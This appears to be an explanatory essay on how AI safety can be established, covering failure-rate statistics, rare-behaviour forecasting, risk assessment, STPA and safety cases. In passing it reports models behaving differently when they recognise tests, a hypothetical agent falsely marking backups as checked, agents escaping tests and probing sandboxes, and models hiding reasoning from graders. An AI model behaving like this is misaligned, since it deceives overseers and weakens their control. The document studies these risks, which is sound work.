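A claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of less than one in a million needs about three million. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

The trials also have to resemble real use, which developers sometimes understand only after the trials are over. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the existing pre-release tests had not captured, so the company paused access and built new tests. More trials of the same kind will not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

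The rule also assumes that the developer tests one finished system. If the developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of $3/n$ and therefore a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck, another example of the optimizer's curse.

### Why testing runs out

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper applied this reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Some aviation requirements limit the chance of catastrophic failure to less than one in a billion per flight hour, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Testers would need about three billion failure-free hours to show this, which would take a thousand computers more than 300 years.

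Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but at such low rates this also takes impractically long. The other is to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs, but that brings back the problem of proving independence. Aviation regulators therefore set requirements for how engineers specify, review and test software, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. These requirements are strictest where a fault could bring down the aircraft.

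The argument concerns extremely low failure rates, so testing can still help to establish less strict bounds. A developer can collect 30,000 answers from a chatbot in an afternoon and may be able to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 times. Agents are harder to test. If each task takes eight hours, three million trials would take 10,000 copies 100 days, and by then the developer would probably have a new version to test. Somebody would also have to check whether each trial had done any harm.

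Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with that rate would produce about one harmful answer a day if people asked it a million questions a day. People now ask language models billions of questions a day.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Testers might be able to predict how a model would behave over a billion trials without running them all. Most tests put each question to a model once and record whether the answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Even a question that the model almost always refuses has a small probability of producing a harmful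 answer.

They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ reaches. For the riskiest questions, they assume that

$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the sample. The table shows an invented example in which $k$ is about 0.3:

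| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who asked 1,000 questions would probably see no harmful answers. But the tester could forecast from the first two rows that 100,000 questions asked after release would include one that draws a harmful answer a tenth of the time.

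Jones and colleagues tested a method for forecasting risk on Claude models, using questions about making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of forecasts of the riskiest question, the method's estimate was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a normal curve. Estimates that are too low give developers false confidence. But the typical error in this broader set was a factor of about 50, so the method can warn developers of a risk but can't measure it precisely.

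The forecasts also assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. An attacker who studies the model and adapts, or an agent that searches for gaps, would break this assumption. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of questions. Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of questions would need only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked this, and a line fitted to ten points can be well off at that scale.

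The method depends on measuring very small probabilities, which is expensive. Angell and colleagues made this cheaper by using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the adjustment. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$ and $q(x)$ is the unsafe version's, the estimated risk from $k$ answers is

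$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, a tester would expect 50 harmful ones. Each counts for only a thousandth, so the estimate comes out at one in 10,000. The original model would probably have given no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

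Angell and colleagues found that the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that testing one answer per request can be misleading. When they took only the most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

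However, testers need access to the model's internals to use the unsafe version, and that version must fail in the same ways as the original. Harmless-looking changes in wording also shifted the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a careful estimate for one question may be badly wrong when the question is reworded.

### Adding up the ways to fail

These methods measure behaviour that testers already know to look for. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts earlier, by listing the ways a system could cause harm. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. An assessor traces each sequence that could end in an accident, estimating how likely each step is and how severe the result would be. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the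 containment leaks one time in ten. If the failures are independent, this sequence releases radiation once in a million years.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why it is difficult to show that a bound holds for AI. An assessor can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network does not divide into such parts. A capable system may also fail in ways that no assessor has mapped. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

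Assessors adapt the method in three ways. They start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access instead of its parts. They trace how each of these could lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from the harms. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, usually orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each estimate.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise figure, but ranges widen quickly when multiplied together. Suppose an agent can cause a serious data leak only if it gains extra access (between 1% and 10% likely in a year), monitors miss it (0.1% to 1%) and the data are sensitive (10% to 100%). The yearly chance of a leak is then between one in a million and one in a thousand, a range so wide that a company and its critics could both use it to support their case.

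Hansson objects that such assessments leave out anything nobody can assign a probability to. A sequence of events that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total risk, as if it were impossible. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unknown risks, but its size is also a matter of judgement. PRA is probably more useful for exposing disagreements than for certifying safety, because an outsider can challenge an estimate of 1% to 10% for one step much more easily than an unexplained verdict of "low risk".

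### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson argues that engineers should not treat safety as a kind of reliability. A pressure tank with thicker walls is more reliable because it bursts less often, but it is not necessarily safer, because when it does burst, it does so at a higher pressure and with more force. Accidents can also happen when nothing breaks. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. As far as investigators could tell, the sensors and software had worked as designed.

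In Leveson's account, accidents happen because an organisation has failed to enforce the constraints that keep a system safe. Managers and regulators enforce these constraints, as do designers and operators. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. They include looking for hazards in the whole system instead of its components, and making sure that designers, operators and the people affected share an understanding of how the system works.

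One of Dobbe's examples is a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers have to stay attentive. US investigators found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A more accurate camera would address only part of this. On Dobbe's reading, Tesla needed to enforce a constraint, either that the car can detect such trucks or that nobody can use Autopilot where it might meet one.

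Leveson's method for finding missing constraints, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has four steps. To illustrate them, suppose a company uses an AI agent to install software updates on its servers, and an engineer approves each update.

First, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which system states could lead to them. Here the loss is the destruction of customer records. The hazard is a server starting an update without a working backup, so the constraint is that no update may start without one.

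Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what, and what information comes back. A manager sets targets for the engineer, who approves the agent's requests, and the agent sends commands to the servers. A backup program reports to the agent and the engineer whether each backup is complete.

Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
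|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent does not install an urgent security fix |
| Given when unsafe | It updates a server that has no working backup |
| Wrong time or order | It updates the main server before the trial server has finished |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops halfway, leaving servers on incompatible versions |

Fourth, they look for reasons why these things might happen. The backup program may report success once it has copied a file, without checking that anyone can restore it. The engineer may approve 60 requests at once because the manager counts updates per week. An agent rewarded for speed in training may learn to mark backups as checked when they are not. Only the last of these faults lies in the AI model. These findings lead to new constraints, such as requiring a separate program to test each backup and preventing the agent from editing the results.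 The manager may also have to stop counting updates. None of this requires estimating a probability.

Dobbe says any controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applies these requirements to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials who used a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The scoring system had faults that better average accuracy would not have fixed. It based its scores on illegitimate information, had no model of how an accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguards for people it wrongly flagged.

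In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied STPA and an older method to image generators. They found hazards in the models, in how development teams worked together and in how people used the product, even though they knew little about the models' internal workings. Published trials on AI like this one show that analysts can produce a useful list of hazards, but not that the list is complete or that companies using STPA have fewer accidents.

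STPA's attention to management fits the events of 2026. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm, so the missing control action was a human one. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, described the company's culture as "broken" and called for the layers of redundancy and slow planning found at nuclear plants. This is one former employee's account, but testing the model alone could not confirm or refute it.

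### Making the case for safety

Operators in several British industries must present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators formally introduced the idea for nuclear power in 1965. A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the updating agent, the main claim might be that it will not destroy customer records. One supporting claim would be that every server has a working backup, and the evidence would be the results of restoration tests. The case must also include an argument that those tests are good evidence for the claim.

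*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain, in a safety case, why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In another 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer might make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

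In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety assurance researchers at the University of York, criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases. Their main objection is that most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. A proper safety case begins before the system is built and continues until it goes out of use. For an AI model, it would cover the choice of training data and whether a new design makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. They also found weak reasoning in published examples, including one that presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supports it.

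A safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006, for example, a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

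Feakins and colleagues sketch a better case that covers a model from development to use, but they support it with existing AI safety research. The clearer structure makes gaps in the evidence easier to see but doesn't fill them. They also acknowledge a problem with the usual definition of risk as probability combined with severity. Human extinction may count as infinitely severe, in which case even a negligible chance that a model causes it makes the risk infinite. British safety law generally requires operators to reduce risks until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A factory can apply that rule, but it is much harder to apply when a company makes the decision and the possible victims include everyone else.

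### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI moved partway towards this broader kind of safety case after its agents escaped from their tests. Its earlier *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers released models, along with some internal uses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

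The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a plan in which developers would check that training tasks do not reward cheating. They would also track how often models recognise tests, and could block further training if the rate exceeds set limits. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it. Developers would use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically.

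These guidelines address the criticism that AI safety cases come too late, but they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further. It says that safety cases have already been introduced, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a great improvement.

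### The missing evidence

Tests establish only lower limits on what a frontier model can do, as Wisakanto and colleagues note, so a safety case still lacks a good upper limit. Arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm are therefore weakest when the model is close to being capable of it.

A long argument can also fail even when each of its claims is probably true. If a case depends on 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 36%. Wisakanto and colleagues add that assessors may make the argument easier by defining the setting too narrowly. A case that assumed no internet access would have been no use for Anthropic's misconfigured tests in 2026, however good the rest of it was.

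Someone also has to try to prove the safety case wrong. Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She wants them to look for ways it is unsafe. OpenAI's reviews may go to an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, neither of which is an independent regulator. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. This could help with another gap that Feakins and colleagues identify, the lack of agreed standards for AI safety cases.

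In December, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed capability threshold. It suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

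The most relevant evidence may come from using AI systems to attack the safeguards. OpenAI says that teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside its training systems. This is a much harder test than random trials, because the attackers search for gaps as a misbehaving model would. But the $3/n$ rule does not apply to the result. The safety case has to cover the next model, and a thousand failed escape attempts by current models are not a random sample of what that model will try.
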